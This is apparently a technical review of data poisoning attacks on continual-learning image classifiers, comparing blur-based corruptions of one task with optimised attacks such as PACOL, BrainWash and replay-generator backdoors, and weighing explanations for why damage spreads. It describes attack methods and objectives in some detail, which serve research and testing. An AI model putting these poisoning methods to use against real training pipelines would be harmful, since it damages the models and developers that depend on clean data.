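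Total losses can hide how far the damage has spread. On CIFAR-100 with LwF, BASE and MULTIBASE cause similar total losses of 9.7 and 8.3 points. With BASE, the poisoned task accounts for 2.7 points and the other five tasks for 7.0, while with MULTIBASE the poisoned task accounts for 5.5 and the others for only 2.8. This difference matters a great deal to a developer who could retrain the ten poisoned classes later.

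The comparison also depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a proportion of clean accuracy. Under BAIT on CIFAR-100, earlier and later tasks lost almost the same number of points. But the clean network had only 30.6 per cent accuracy on earlier tasks and 69.7 per cent on later ones, so the attack removed 23 per cent of its accuracy on earlier tasks and 11 per cent on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues mean proportions when they write that earlier tasks are damaged much more than later ones. Their tables mostly support this for LwF, except under MULTIBAIT on Tiny ImageNet, where earlier tasks lost 6 per cent of their accuracy and later tasks 10 per cent.

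LwM's results on CIFAR-100 are again close to LwF's. Its total accuracy was 49.3 per cent without poisoning, and fell by 9.3 points under both BASE and BAIT, 9.4 under MULTIBASE and 5.3 under MULTIBAIT.

### Which variant does the most harm

The next table shows the change in LwF's final accuracy, averaged over the uncorrupted tasks. It excludes the poisoned task because some loss of accuracy there would be unsurprising under any training method.

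| Dataset | Classes in the poisoned task | BASE | BAIT | MULTIBASE | MULTIBAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | −0.9 | −16.1 | not run | not run |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | −8.4 | −7.2 | −3.4 | −3.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | −9.2 | −4.9 | −1.2 | −3.5 |

Pawlak and colleagues write that BAIT attacks are stronger than BASE attacks while corrupting far fewer images. They base this on CIFAR-100 plots comparing the two variants under each of the benchmark's corruptions. In the tables, which use Gaussian blur, BAIT was much stronger on CIFAR-10, but BASE did slightly more harm to the uncorrupted tasks on CIFAR-100 and nearly twice as much on Tiny ImageNet. BAIT did more harm to later tasks on both CIFAR datasets with LwF, but on Tiny ImageNet later tasks lost 3.9 points under BAIT and 7.3 under BASE.

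BAIT did more damage per corrupted image than BASE on CIFAR-100, where it caused most of BASE's damage with half as many corrupted images. On Tiny ImageNet this advantage nearly disappeared, since BAIT used half as many corrupted images and did about half the damage.

As the poisoned task grows from 2 to 10 to 20 classes across the three datasets, the total loss under BASE rises from 2.7 to 9.7 to 11.6 points. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes in the task and in the dataset as a whole. The loss under BAIT, however, falls from 14.5 to 8.9 to 6.2 points. The number of classes may well explain both trends, but the datasets differ in other ways too. Tiny ImageNet uses larger images, a different network and different blur settings at each severity, and the CIFAR-10 sequence lacks a large first task. Splitting CIFAR-100 into tasks of different sizes, with everything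 else fixed, would be an easy way to test whether the number of classes is the cause. Until someone does this, a tester has no good basis for choosing between BASE and BAIT in advance and should run both.

Pawlak and colleagues also report that several corruptions do less damage than one. They support this with BAIT runs on CIFAR-100 in which the effect on earlier and later tasks shrank as they added corruptions. Averaged over the uncorrupted tasks, the LwF results agree with this claim in all four comparisons that the table allows. However, the results for later tasks alone sometimes show the opposite. On CIFAR-100, later tasks lost 1.1 points under BASE and 3.6 under MULTIBASE with LwF, and 0.7 and 4.9 points with LwM. On Tiny ImageNet, they lost 3.9 points under BAIT and 6.7 under MULTIBAIT.

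EWC's total on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.0 point under BASE and 3.1 under MULTIBASE, but the extra loss was entirely in the poisoned task. The other tasks did about as well as in the clean run under both attacks, so this result is little evidence of whether several corruptions spread more damage to other tasks than one does.

The single corruption in the tables is always Gaussian blur, while the MULTI variants combine it with four others, which makes the results hard to compare. If blur is the most harmful of the five, mixing in the others would weaken the attack even if the number of corruptions had no effect. Running each of the five alone and comparing the mixture with their average would separate the effect of the number of corruptions from the effect of which ones are used.

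### Low starting accuracy and the time of measurement

EWC had a total accuracy of 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 before any attack. A network that gives the same answer to every image scores 10 per cent, so an attack could lower EWC's accuracy by only about eight points before reaching that level. BAIT lowered the total by 3.4 points for EWC and 14.5 points for LwF. On the earlier tasks, however, it removed 7.9 of the clean EWC network's 11.6 points, about two thirds, while LwF lost 30 per cent of its accuracy.

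Uniform blur even seemed to help. The total rose by 0.4 points because the uncorrupted tasks gained more than the poisoned task lost. In class-incremental learning, the network chooses among all classes for every image, so if it rarely predicts the two blurred classes, it will make fewer mistakes on images of the other eight. This may explain the gain. Before running any attack, a tester should check that the clean system is accurate enough for a drop in accuracy to be measurable.

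On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of EWC was 33.9 per cent, which left more room for accuracy to fall, but the final losses outside the poisoned task were still close to zero. Immediately after the poisoned task, however, the clean network had 27.8 per cent accuracy on the earlier tasks, while two of the four attacked networks had 15.2 and 20.1 per cent. By the end of the sequence, the clean network had forgotten so much that its accuracy on those tasks was 17.8 per cent, and all four attacked networks were within about a percentage point of it.

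The gap closed partly because the clean network kept forgetting, as EWC networks do in this setting. The network that had fallen to 15.2 per cent also regained some accuracy on its earlier tasks while training on two further clean ones, since none of the four finished below about 17.5 per cent. Part of the immediate loss was therefore temporary, but it would still have affected a developer who deploys the model after every task, until the next update.

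With LwF on Tiny ImageNet, uniform blur reduced accuracy on earlier tasks from 39.8 to 21.2 per cent immediately after the poisoned task, a loss of 18.6 points. By the end the loss had shrunk to 10.5 points, but the poisoned network had not recovered. Relative to the clean run, its accuracy was 47 per cent lower at the first measurement and 46 per cent lower at the second, so both networks had forgotten at about the same proportional rate in between.

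The early measurement can also mislead. Immediately after the third CIFAR-10 task, EWC's accuracy on that task's clean test images was 40.6 per cent in the BAIT run, compared with 34.3 per cent in the clean run. But in the BAIT run, accuracy on the two earlier tasks had fallen from 22.2 to 6.3 per cent.

### How strong the corruption must be

In further runs with LwF on CIFAR-100, Pawlak and colleagues varied the severity of the corruption under BAIT. At severity 1, accuracy fell slightly on the poisoned task and stayed about the same as in the clean run on the others. They compare this level of corruption to data augmentation, the small random changes that developers deliberately make to training images. At higher severities, the losses grew on all tasks, including the uncorrupted ones. An attacker can therefore strengthen the attack by raising the severity, but this also makes the corruption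 easier to see.

The result for severity 1 applies to the CIFAR presets and may not hold on Tiny ImageNet, where the contrast preset at severity 1 is as strong as the CIFAR contrast preset at severity 3.

### How much of a class must be corrupted

The share of corrupted images matters more than the severity of the corruption, according to Pawlak and colleagues. They tested BASE and BAIT with different combinations of severity and share. When they corrupted at least 90 per cent of the images in each affected class, accuracy fell even at some of the lower severities. With smaller shares, the loss was negligible even at the highest severity. For BAIT on CIFAR-100, corrupting 80 per cent of the images in the five affected classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them.

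They present these results as plots, so 90 per cent is only a rough boundary. The attacker must still corrupt nearly all of each class, because at 80 per cent corruption the roughly 100 sharp images left in each CIFAR-100 class prevented most of the damage. Pawlak and colleagues count this as a limitation of the attack, since a supplier who mixes in clean images to make it weaker and less conspicuous loses nearly all of the effect. A supplier who provides only three quarters of each class, with an honest supplier providing the rest, could probably also do little harm in this way.

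The experiments do not show whether the share or the number of clean images matters. In a class of 5,000 images, corrupting 98 per cent would still leave 100 sharp ones. Larger classes would be safer than the 90 per cent figure implies if 100 sharp images are enough whatever the class size, but no safer if the network needs a tenth or more of its images to be sharp. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so one could test this by comparing corruption shares of 80, 90, 98 and 100 per cent on both CIFAR datasets, with the same network, the same blur and equal numbers of classes per task.

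## Why damage spreads beyond the corrupted task

Pawlak and colleagues measured the damage in detail but ran few experiments to explain it. Their results and related research suggest four possible causes: a shortcut created by half-class corruption, the lack of sharp images from other classes during training, LwF's reliance on the old network's responses to blurred images, and a shift in the statistics the network uses to normalise its internal signals. Several could operate at once, and their relative importance seems to depend on how many classes the poisoned task contains.

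### Blur as a shortcut

The most direct evidence comes from half-class corruption (BAIT) on CIFAR-10. Pawlak and colleagues published a confusion matrix for it, a table of how often the finished network assigned images of each class to every other class. With classes numbered from 0, the poisoned task contained classes 4 and 5, and only class 4 had corrupted training images. On clean test images, the network almost never predicted class 4. It predicted class 5 far too often, which also lowered accuracy on other classes. (The caption places the attack on the second task and the text on the third. Classes 4 and 5 are the third pair, so the caption probably counts from zero.)

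The average accuracies fit this pattern. With LwF, final accuracy averaged 41.9 per cent across the two classes. If accuracy on class 4 was close to zero, accuracy on class 5 must have been about 84 per cent, far above the clean run's average of 50.2 per cent for the pair.

During training, every blurred image belonged to class 4 and every sharp one to class 5, so the network could separate them without looking at the objects. All the test images were sharp, including those from the eight classes in other tasks, which would explain why some of those were assigned to class 5. In Li and Hoiem's definition of LwF, the new-task loss covers only the new classes and the distillation loss covers only the old ones, so nothing in training penalises a high class 5 score on every sharp image. This explanation is an inference, since nobody has traced the wrong predictions to sharpness itself. A tester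 could check it by blurring the test images and seeing whether predictions move from class 5 to class 4.

Research on unlearnable data, which is data altered so that nobody can train a useful model on it, supports the shortcut explanation. *CUDA* (2023) makes such data by blurring the images of each class with that class's own filter. Blurring alone lowered clean test accuracy by only about 4 per cent, so most of the harm came from the link between filter and class. However, *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on CUDA data could still generalise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, so a network does not always rely on an available shortcut. Both papers alter whole training sets, so they help explain the loss on corrupted classes but not the loss on other tasks.

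Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, studied the spread itself, using a design close to BAIT's. They split CIFAR-100 into tasks of ten classes. In a biased task, up to 99 per cent of the training images were grey in half the classes and coloured in the other half. They then took the test images that the network classified correctly, switched each between colour and grey, and counted how many it got wrong. With both LwF and EWC, a biased task made the network depend more on colour in an unbiased one, whether the biased task came first or second. The effect of a biased first task was still measurable after nine unbiased tasks.

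A shortcut can therefore spread in both directions, but Lee and colleagues did not find the loss of accuracy that BAIT causes. In their ten-task runs, accuracy on the affected task was about the same with and without the bias. Those runs were task-incremental, so the network never had to choose between classes from different tasks. In a class-incremental experiment with a watermark as the shortcut, they found no spread to the earlier task. They suggest that the network already favoured the newest classes so strongly that the bias made no visible difference.

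The shortcut explains less when the poisoned task has more classes. On CIFAR-100, MULTIBASE links each corruption to two of the ten classes, while the blur in BASE gives no clue to the class. With LwF, the poisoned task lost about twice as much accuracy under MULTIBASE as under BASE, as expected, but the uncorrupted tasks lost less than half as much. On Tiny ImageNet, even the poisoned task lost less under MULTIBASE. The damage may spread less because MULTIBASE leaves no class sharp, so the model is not led to assign sharp test images to a new class. This cannot fully explain the difference, because MULTIBAIT leaves as many classes sharp as BAIT and did only about half as much damage to the uncorrupted tasks.

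### Training without images from other tasks

Whether blur predicts a class depends on the other images in the same training session. On CIFAR-10, the possibilities are as follows:

| Attack | Training data | A blurred training image is | A sharp training image is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Poisoned task alone | always class 4 | always class 5 |
| BAIT | All ten classes | always class 4 | class 5 one time in nine |
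| BASE | Poisoned task alone | class 4 or 5, equally often | absent |
| BASE | All ten classes | class 4 or 5, equally often | never class 4 or 5 |

In joint training under BAIT, the loss would push a network away from putting every sharp image in class 5, because that rule would be wrong eight times out of nine. When the network trains on the poisoned task alone, the rule is always right, so the loss doesn't discourage it.

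The table also explains why BASE reduced accuracy on the poisoned classes to nearly zero in joint training, where blur becomes a shortcut. In the sequential run, all the images in the task have the same blur, so the network has to tell the classes apart by what remains of shape and colour, which also helps it classify sharp test images. Replay brings the shortcut back. In runs with plain sequential training and 2,000 stored images, BASE reduced accuracy on the poisoned classes of both CIFAR datasets to 0.0 per cent without harming the other tasks.

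Pawlak and colleagues say that isolation makes poisoning more harmful in continual learning. This is the best supported of the four explanations, because the damage to other tasks disappeared when the network also trained on those tasks' images, through either joint training or replay. Isolation explains why nothing corrects a harmful change to the weights, but not why blurred images cause that change. Pawlak and colleagues also did not add a replay buffer to LwF itself, so the replay runs differ from the main ones in more than the stored images.

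### Distillation on blurred images

On a blurred task, LwF can only train the network to keep its old responses to blurred images. Blur removes fine detail, so filters that respond to fine texture produce almost no signal throughout the task. Training could then change how the network uses those filters with little effect on the distillation loss, even if the earlier classes depend on them. No experiment has tested this directly.

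If blurred distillation inputs cause the damage, BASE should harm earlier tasks more than BAIT does, because BASE blurs twice as many images. This happened with LwF on the two datasets with larger tasks, where earlier tasks lost nearly twice as many points under BASE as under BAIT. On CIFAR-10, earlier tasks lost far more under BAIT, which fits the shortcut explanation much better. Shifted normalisation statistics could also produce the result on the two datasets with larger tasks.

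BAIT removed most of EWC's accuracy on the earlier CIFAR-10 tasks. EWC uses no distillation, so half-class corruption can do harm without it. But uniform blur caused lasting damage to earlier tasks only with LwF and LwM, which both use distillation. This would be good evidence for the distillation explanation if EWC had been more accurate to begin with.

Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt Your Teacher*, came closer to testing the explanation. They studied exemplar-free methods that use distillation and found that the old network's internal responses shift substantially on images unlike those it trained on. This raises the distillation loss, and training then changes the new network in ways that do not help it retain what it learned earlier. They traced much of the problem to batch normalisation.

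### Shifted normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network so that they keep a similar range. For a signal $h$ in one channel of a layer, it computes

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the signal over the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses running averages of those values. In the software library PyTorch, the default running average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each batch. After 40 batches, less than 2 per cent of the original value remains. A ten-class CIFAR-100 task in batches of 128 fills about 40 batches, so a single pass through the task is enough to replace the statistics of all earlier tasks.

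The network normalises test images from old tasks with statistics from the newest task. *Continual Normalization* (2022) calls this the cross-task normalisation effect and reports that it increased forgetting in an experiment on pixel-shuffled MNIST. *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* (2023) analyses the same bias towards recent data. Both papers consider ordinary task sequences, but blur should make the mismatch worse. If blurring the newest task's images halves the standard deviation of an edge detector's signal, a sharp test image will produce a normalised signal about twice as large as it should be, as long as the weights stay the same.

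However, this mismatch at test time cannot explain most of the final damage. In the main experiments, two clean tasks follow the poisoned one, and the running averages adjust to sharp images early in the first clean task. If the blurred statistics were the main problem, the network should then recover. But with LwF and uniform blur on Tiny ImageNet, the proportional loss on earlier tasks was almost the same at the end as immediately after the poisoned task, so any lasting harm must be in the weights.

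Szatkowski and colleagues describe how the damage could spread to earlier tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the old network's normalisation statistics fixed while the new network's statistics follow the new images. The two networks' outputs then differ partly because they normalise the same image differently. The distillation loss penalises this difference as if it were forgetting, so training changes the weights to compensate, which overwrites knowledge from earlier tasks.

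Their remedy lets the old network update its normalisation statistics on the new images as well. To find out whether the statistics were really responsible, they also tried training the old network on the new data, either beforehand or alongside the new network, with its statistics fixed or free to change. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on clean CIFAR-100 in ten tasks:

| Training of the old network's weights | Statistics fixed | Statistics updated |
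|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 32.2 |
| All layers, beforehand | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Normalisation layers only, beforehand | 27.6 | 31.2 |
| All layers, alongside | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| Normalisation layers only, alongside | 27.3 | 31.4 |

Training the old network made little difference unless its batch normalisation statistics could change, and updating only those statistics worked as well as any other approach. Replacing batch normalisation with two common alternatives lowered final accuracy to about 22 per cent, so removing it is a confounded test of the explanation.

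Szatkowski and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every other task in CIFAR-100 sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks. Updating the normalisation statistics helped more as the noise became stronger. This is the closest existing evidence that corrupted training images do harm through normalisation in an exemplar-free learner. But the researchers corrupted half of the tasks instead of one, did not use blur, and reported accuracy averaged over all tasks, which does not show how much accuracy fell on the clean ones. A direct test would apply their remedy to a sequence with a single blurred task and measure the drop in accuracy on the others.

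### Stronger regularisation

Pawlak and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of LwF's distillation loss, which controls how strongly training favours stability. As $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10, the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1, and the drop on later tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4. They call these drops relative, but the figures are probably percentage points, because 7.1 and 7.4 are also the percentage-point drops for BAIT on CIFAR-100 in their main results, which use $\lambda = 10$.

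Stronger regularisation raises the clean network's accuracy on earlier tasks, so an attack has more accuracy to remove. At $\lambda = 10$, the clean network had 30.6 per cent accuracy on these tasks, and the attack removed 23 per cent of it. If the clean accuracy at $\lambda = 1$ was about 13 per cent, a loss of 3.1 points would be the same proportion. The larger loss under stronger regularisation fits the idea that distillation on blurred images is harmful, but it could also appear if the attack removed a constant share of the accuracy the network had retained.

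Pawlak and colleagues reason that a less plastic network is harder to poison, and that poisoning cannot affect one with fixed weights. This reasoning fits the smaller loss on later tasks. But a large enough $\lambda$ would not necessarily protect the earlier tasks, because LwF constrains the network's responses to the current images, not its weights. If all those images are blurred, the weights can still change in ways that mainly affect sharp images.

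Lee and colleagues found the opposite of both trends. More emphasis on stability increased the spread of a shortcut to later tasks and reduced its spread to earlier ones. The results for later tasks may differ because of the biased task's position. In Lee and colleagues' two-task runs it came first, so the network learned the shortcut without constraint and regularisation then preserved it. Pawlak and colleagues poisoned the fourth task, when strong regularisation already limited what the network could learn from it. Similarly, in longer sequences, Lee and colleagues found that a few biased tasks had little effect under low plasticity, probably because the network did not learn their bias well. The results for earlier tasks may differ only because Lee and colleagues counted predictions that depended on colour instead of measuring lost accuracy.

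Theory has not yet settled why damage spreads beyond the corrupted task. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that no defence succeeds in regularisation-based continual learning if the attacker can poison a fixed proportion of all tasks with unlimited noise or pattern shifts. Their result does not cover an attacker who poisons a single task in a long sequence.

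### Shifted class boundaries

An attack could also work by collapsing the network's internal representation, so that images of different classes become indistinguishable. Pawlak and colleagues looked for this by plotting the network's outputs for clean CIFAR-10 test images, with and without a BAIT attack. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as points on a flat map, placing similar items close together where possible.

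In the t-SNE plots, the classes did not merge into one cluster after the attack. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the network's misclassification of clean images to a subtle shift rather than a collapse. They argue that this misalignment carries over into later tasks and slightly distorts the boundaries between classes there too. The plots are good evidence against a total collapse but weaker evidence for the shift and its spread to later tasks, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances or cluster sizes, and Pawlak and colleagues did not measure the shift numerically.

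The shift may lie in the last layer, which turns features into class scores, or in the features themselves. One could test this by freezing all the other layers and retraining the last one on clean images of every class. If accuracy returned to that of a clean network retrained the same way, the features would be largely intact.

### The first task and critical learning periods

Pawlak and colleagues also ran BAIT with Gaussian blur on each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks in turn. Poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to the rest of the sequence, and the network struggled to learn useful patterns afterwards. The network has no earlier tasks to forget when it learns the first one, so all the damage to other tasks comes from failing to learn or retain later ones. The first task also has only two classes, so a network starting from random weights can solve it by detecting blur alone.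 A larger first task, such as the 50 classes in the CIFAR-100 sequence, might leave the network with more useful features, but there are no results for that case.

Early blur can do lasting harm in ordinary training too. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a varying number of epochs, or passes through the data, they switched to the original images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error remained higher than normal, by a factor of up to three. A blurred interval of 40 epochs did the most harm near the start of training and little or none later. They named this early phase a critical learning period, after the phase in which a cataract can permanently impair a young animal's sight.

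The harm depended on the type of fault. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down images or shuffled labels, and replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise but learns from blur that they have no fine detail. They used Fisher information, the quantity behind EWC's penalty, to estimate which layers the network relied on. Training on sharp images led it to rely mostly on the middle layers. Prolonged blur shifted that reliance to the upper layers, where it stayed after the images became sharp. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar behaviour in much simpler networks, so the effect does not require a particular modern architecture.

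The similarity to the first-task result is suggestive, but the experiments differ in two ways. Achille and colleagues blurred every class, while the position experiment used BAIT, so the shortcut could explain its result. They also later trained the network on sharp images of the same classes, which a continual learner never receives. This may be why late blur was harmless in their experiments but not in the third or fourth task of a sequence.

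Later work suggests that the damage need not be permanent. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the effect and removed most of the damage by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images arrived. The continual learning runs on CIFAR-10 already raise the learning rate to 0.05 at the start of every task, yet poisoning the first task still did severe harm, so an ordinary critical period is unlikely to be the whole explanation. LwF might counteract the reset, because its distillation loss penalizes the network for departing from the responses it learned on the poisoned task.

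Pawlak also corrupted only some of the classes during the early phase and found that resetting the learning rate helped less in that case. The network often assigned images of the always-clean classes to the classes that had been corrupted, whereas in the BAIT confusion matrix the network almost never predicted the corrupted class. Pawlak's later training on sharp images of every class probably explains the difference, since it removed the link between blur and class.

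The same study compared types of corruption applied to all classes. At severity 5, early Gaussian blur reduced final accuracy by less than 2 points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise each reduced it by more. At severity 9, beyond the benchmark's normal scale, pixelation was the most harmful of the three types tested and noise was the least. A tester studying the effects of a poisoned first task should therefore not rely on Gaussian blur alone.

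Brief early blur can even help. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models on CIFAR-10 with strong blur for 13 epochs, weaker blur for 27, and mostly sharp images for the remaining 160, with some blurred ones mixed in. This reduced errors on corrupted test images but slightly lowered accuracy on clean ones. They call the critical-period hypothesis incomplete, though they accept that it holds for accuracy on clean images. Their fully blurred phase ended after 40 epochs, about when Achille and colleagues began to see severe damage. A poisoned CIFAR-10 task lasts 200 epochs, and the model sees no sharp images of the corrupted classes afterward.

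## How corrupted tasks compare with other poisoning attacks

Blurring a supplier's images is among the crudest ways to poison a continual learner. Since 2020, researchers have published more elaborate attacks, most of which calculate changes to the training data that make the network forget earlier tasks. Some need only a few images or can target a single task, but the attacker usually has to know the network's weights or have images from the targeted task.

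### Backdoors that plant false memories

The earliest of these attacks were backdoors. In 2020, Umer, Dawson and Polikar proposed one that gives a continual learner a false memory of a task it had learned correctly. Umer and Polikar proposed a version with an imperceptible trigger in 2022. As Liu and Ditzler (2023) describe the procedure in *PACOL*, the network first learns several clean tasks, and the attacker then adds the trigger and a wrong label to some images in a later task. Afterwards, the attacker can use the trigger to make the network misclassify images from an earlier task. According to *BrainWash*, the backdoor keeps working after the network learns more tasks.

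Unlike a supplier who blurs a task's training images, this attacker needs access to the test images and has to mislabel some of the training data.

### Forgetting through matched gradients

The next group of attacks dropped the trigger and tried to make the network forget an old task outright. Liu and Ditzler start from label flipping, which needs no optimisation. The attacker takes images from the old task, gives them wrong labels and slips them into the training data of a new one. A single step of plain training at learning rate $\eta$ then changes the weights $\theta$ to

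$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_{new}, Y_{new}) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_{old}, Y_{wrong})$$

The last term pushes the network towards wrong answers on the old task. However, pictures from an old task look out of place in a new one, and their labels are visibly wrong. PACOL therefore looks for slightly altered images of the new task, with correct labels, that push the weights in nearly the same direction:

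$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_{new} + \delta,\, Y_{new}) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X_{old},\, Y_{wrong})$$

It finds the alteration $\delta$ by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to bring the two gradients closer together, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. It also updates a copy of the network between rounds so the altered images remain effective as the weights change.

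In the main experiments, the attacker tried to make the network forget the first of five tasks by poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the data in the fourth and fifth. The white-box attacker knows the weights and has the first task's data. The black-box attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture, but has a sample of the first task's data and trains a substitute network on it. The table gives the victim's percentage accuracy on the first task when 3 per cent of the data was poisoned. The victim used deep generative replay, in which a second network generates substitutes for old images.

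| Dataset | Clean | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 22.4 |
| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 68.0 | 65.5 | 8.9 |
| Split SVHN (house numbers) | 71.0 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 20.1 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 71.9 |

Label flipping did far more damage than PACOL on the three digit datasets, so the attacker gave up most of the effect by keeping the labels correct. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset here that Pawlak and colleagues also used, PACOL lowered accuracy by about two points. The black-box attack did about as much harm as the white-box attack in three of the four rows, although Liu and Ditzler write that the white-box attack does the most. Access to the weights may therefore matter less than access to data from the old task, which every version of the attack requires.

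The attack also worked on rotated MNIST against methods that penalise changes to important weights. Poisoning 5 per cent of the data lowered first-task accuracy from 63.2 to 55.7 per cent with EWC, and from 54.5 to 42.4 per cent with Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which estimates each weight's importance differently.

PACOL extends the attack in *Targeted data poisoning attacks against continual learning neural networks* (2022), which already used correctly labelled images to force forgetting. Reference lists name the first author of both papers as Li, but the name on the 2023 PACOL preprint is Liu.

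### A noise generator aimed at one task

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, gave the attacker more knowledge and asked for more precision. Their attacker has the network's weights and the training data of every task, and wants the network to forget one task while keeping the others. A small encoder-decoder network takes each image of the new task and produces noise to add to it, up to 0.2 per pixel. Han and colleagues train this generator to maximise

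$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_\theta(x^t), y^t\big) - \sum_{i \neq t,\,N} \mathcal{L}_{kd}\big(f_\theta(x^i), f_{\theta^{N-1}}(x^i)\big)$$

where $t$ is the target task and $N$ the new one. The first term is the victim's error on the target task after learning from the noisy images. The second is a distillation loss, the same device that LwF uses against forgetting. Here it serves the attacker, by penalising noise that changes the network's responses to other tasks.

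The table shows final accuracy (%) on the first of five MNIST tasks when that task was the target. Han and colleagues added the random noise to the images as a control, without optimising it.

| Tasks | Method | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 90.3 | 86.6 | 60.1 |
| Permuted MNIST | SI | 91.0 | 91.5 | 51.9 |
| Split MNIST | EWC | 43.2 | 41.3 | 38.3 |
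| Split MNIST | SI | 47.9 | 46.4 | 39.4 |

On permuted MNIST, the optimised noise harmed the target task much more than random noise did, while the four other tasks stayed within about two and a half points of their clean accuracy. Removing the distillation term made the attack less selective. With EWC, the average accuracy loss on the second to fourth tasks rose from 2.0 points to 7.2, compared with 1.3 in the clean run.

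The split MNIST results are much weaker. Even the clean networks lost most of their accuracy on some tasks, and accuracy on tasks outside the target rose or fell by several points. Han and colleagues attribute these changes to features that digits in different tasks share, such as the strokes of 1 and 7. If so, targeting one task will be harder in realistic sequences, where classes resemble each other, than on permuted MNIST.

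### Poisoning the replay generator

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) assumes access closer to a supplier's. The attacker can change only the current task's samples and cannot see the victim's weights or replayed images. However, the attacker trains a substitute classifier and generator that closely resemble the victim's, which requires some knowledge of the architecture.

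Kang and colleagues wanted the network to learn the poisoned task well and forget it once the next task began. Simple label flipping cannot do this. When they flipped a quarter of the labels on split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20 per cent from the second task on, which any developer would notice. They used a backdoor instead, with a trigger that a small network computes separately for each image. The attacker prepares the task's images in three ways:

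- A small share receive a wrong label and a trigger computed from the image itself.
- Some keep the correct label but receive a trigger computed from a different image, which teaches the classifier that only a matching trigger counts.
- The rest stay clean.

The classifier learns to give wrong answers only when it detects a matching trigger, so its accuracy on clean test images remains high. The replay generator, trained on the same data, learns the general look of the images and their labels but not the triggers, which vary too much from image to image. In later tasks, it therefore produces clean-looking images with wrong labels, and training on them makes the classifier unlearn the old task.

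The attack depends on the generator's failure to copy the trigger. Kang and colleagues found that generators easily reproduced simpler triggers, including squares, triangles and circles in random colours at random positions. The attack might therefore do less damage to a victim whose generator copies triggers more accurately, since replaying them would leave the backdoor intact without causing forgetting on clean images.

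Replay may not protect against blur if a generator produces the replayed images. In their replay runs, Pawlak and colleagues used real stored images, which the attacker could not alter. A generator learns from whatever images the supplier delivers, so one trained on a blurred task would probably generate blurred images in every later session. Pawlak and colleagues did not test this case.

### BrainWash

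*BrainWash* (Abbasi et al., 2024) removed the need for old data. The attacker has the current weights and the images of the next task, but does not know which continual learning method the victim uses.

The first step is model inversion. The attacker picks an old class and adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the network assigns it to that class. Extra terms favour smooth images and require the network's internal signals to match the means and variances stored in its batch normalisation layers, which preserve some information about the images seen earlier. The results stand in for the old tasks' data. In the second step, the attacker looks for noise $\delta$ that solves

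$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{t<T}\mathcal{L}\big(\hat{x}_t, \hat{y}_t;\, \tilde{\theta}(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde{\theta}(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(x_T + \delta,\, y_T;\, \theta), \quad |\delta| < \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ are the artificial images and their labels, and $\tilde{\theta}(\delta)$ are the weights after training on the noisy task. An exact solution would require retraining the network for every candidate noise pattern, so BrainWash approximates the training with a single step. A "reckless" attacker uses only this objective, while a "cautious" one adds a term that rewards accuracy on clean images of the new task.

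The artificial images worked as well as real ones. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with EWC, a clean last task caused 5.2 points of forgetting. The attack raised this to 28.8 points with artificial images and 28.2 with the real old data. Artificial images made without the extra terms in the inversion raised it to 23.6.

Abbasi and colleagues also trained every victim on a last task corrupted with random uniform noise of the same maximum size. This control makes their study the best available evidence on what optimisation adds to a plain corruption. They ran five regularisation-based methods on three datasets, and the table averages their 15 published results for each kind of noise.

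| Last task | Forgetting of earlier tasks (points) | Accuracy on last task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.6 | 62.1 |
| Random noise, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 3.7 | 61.3 |
| Cautious attack, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 11.2 | 47.4 |
| Reckless attack, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 14.2 | 40.8 |
| Random noise, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 13.7 | 49.0 |
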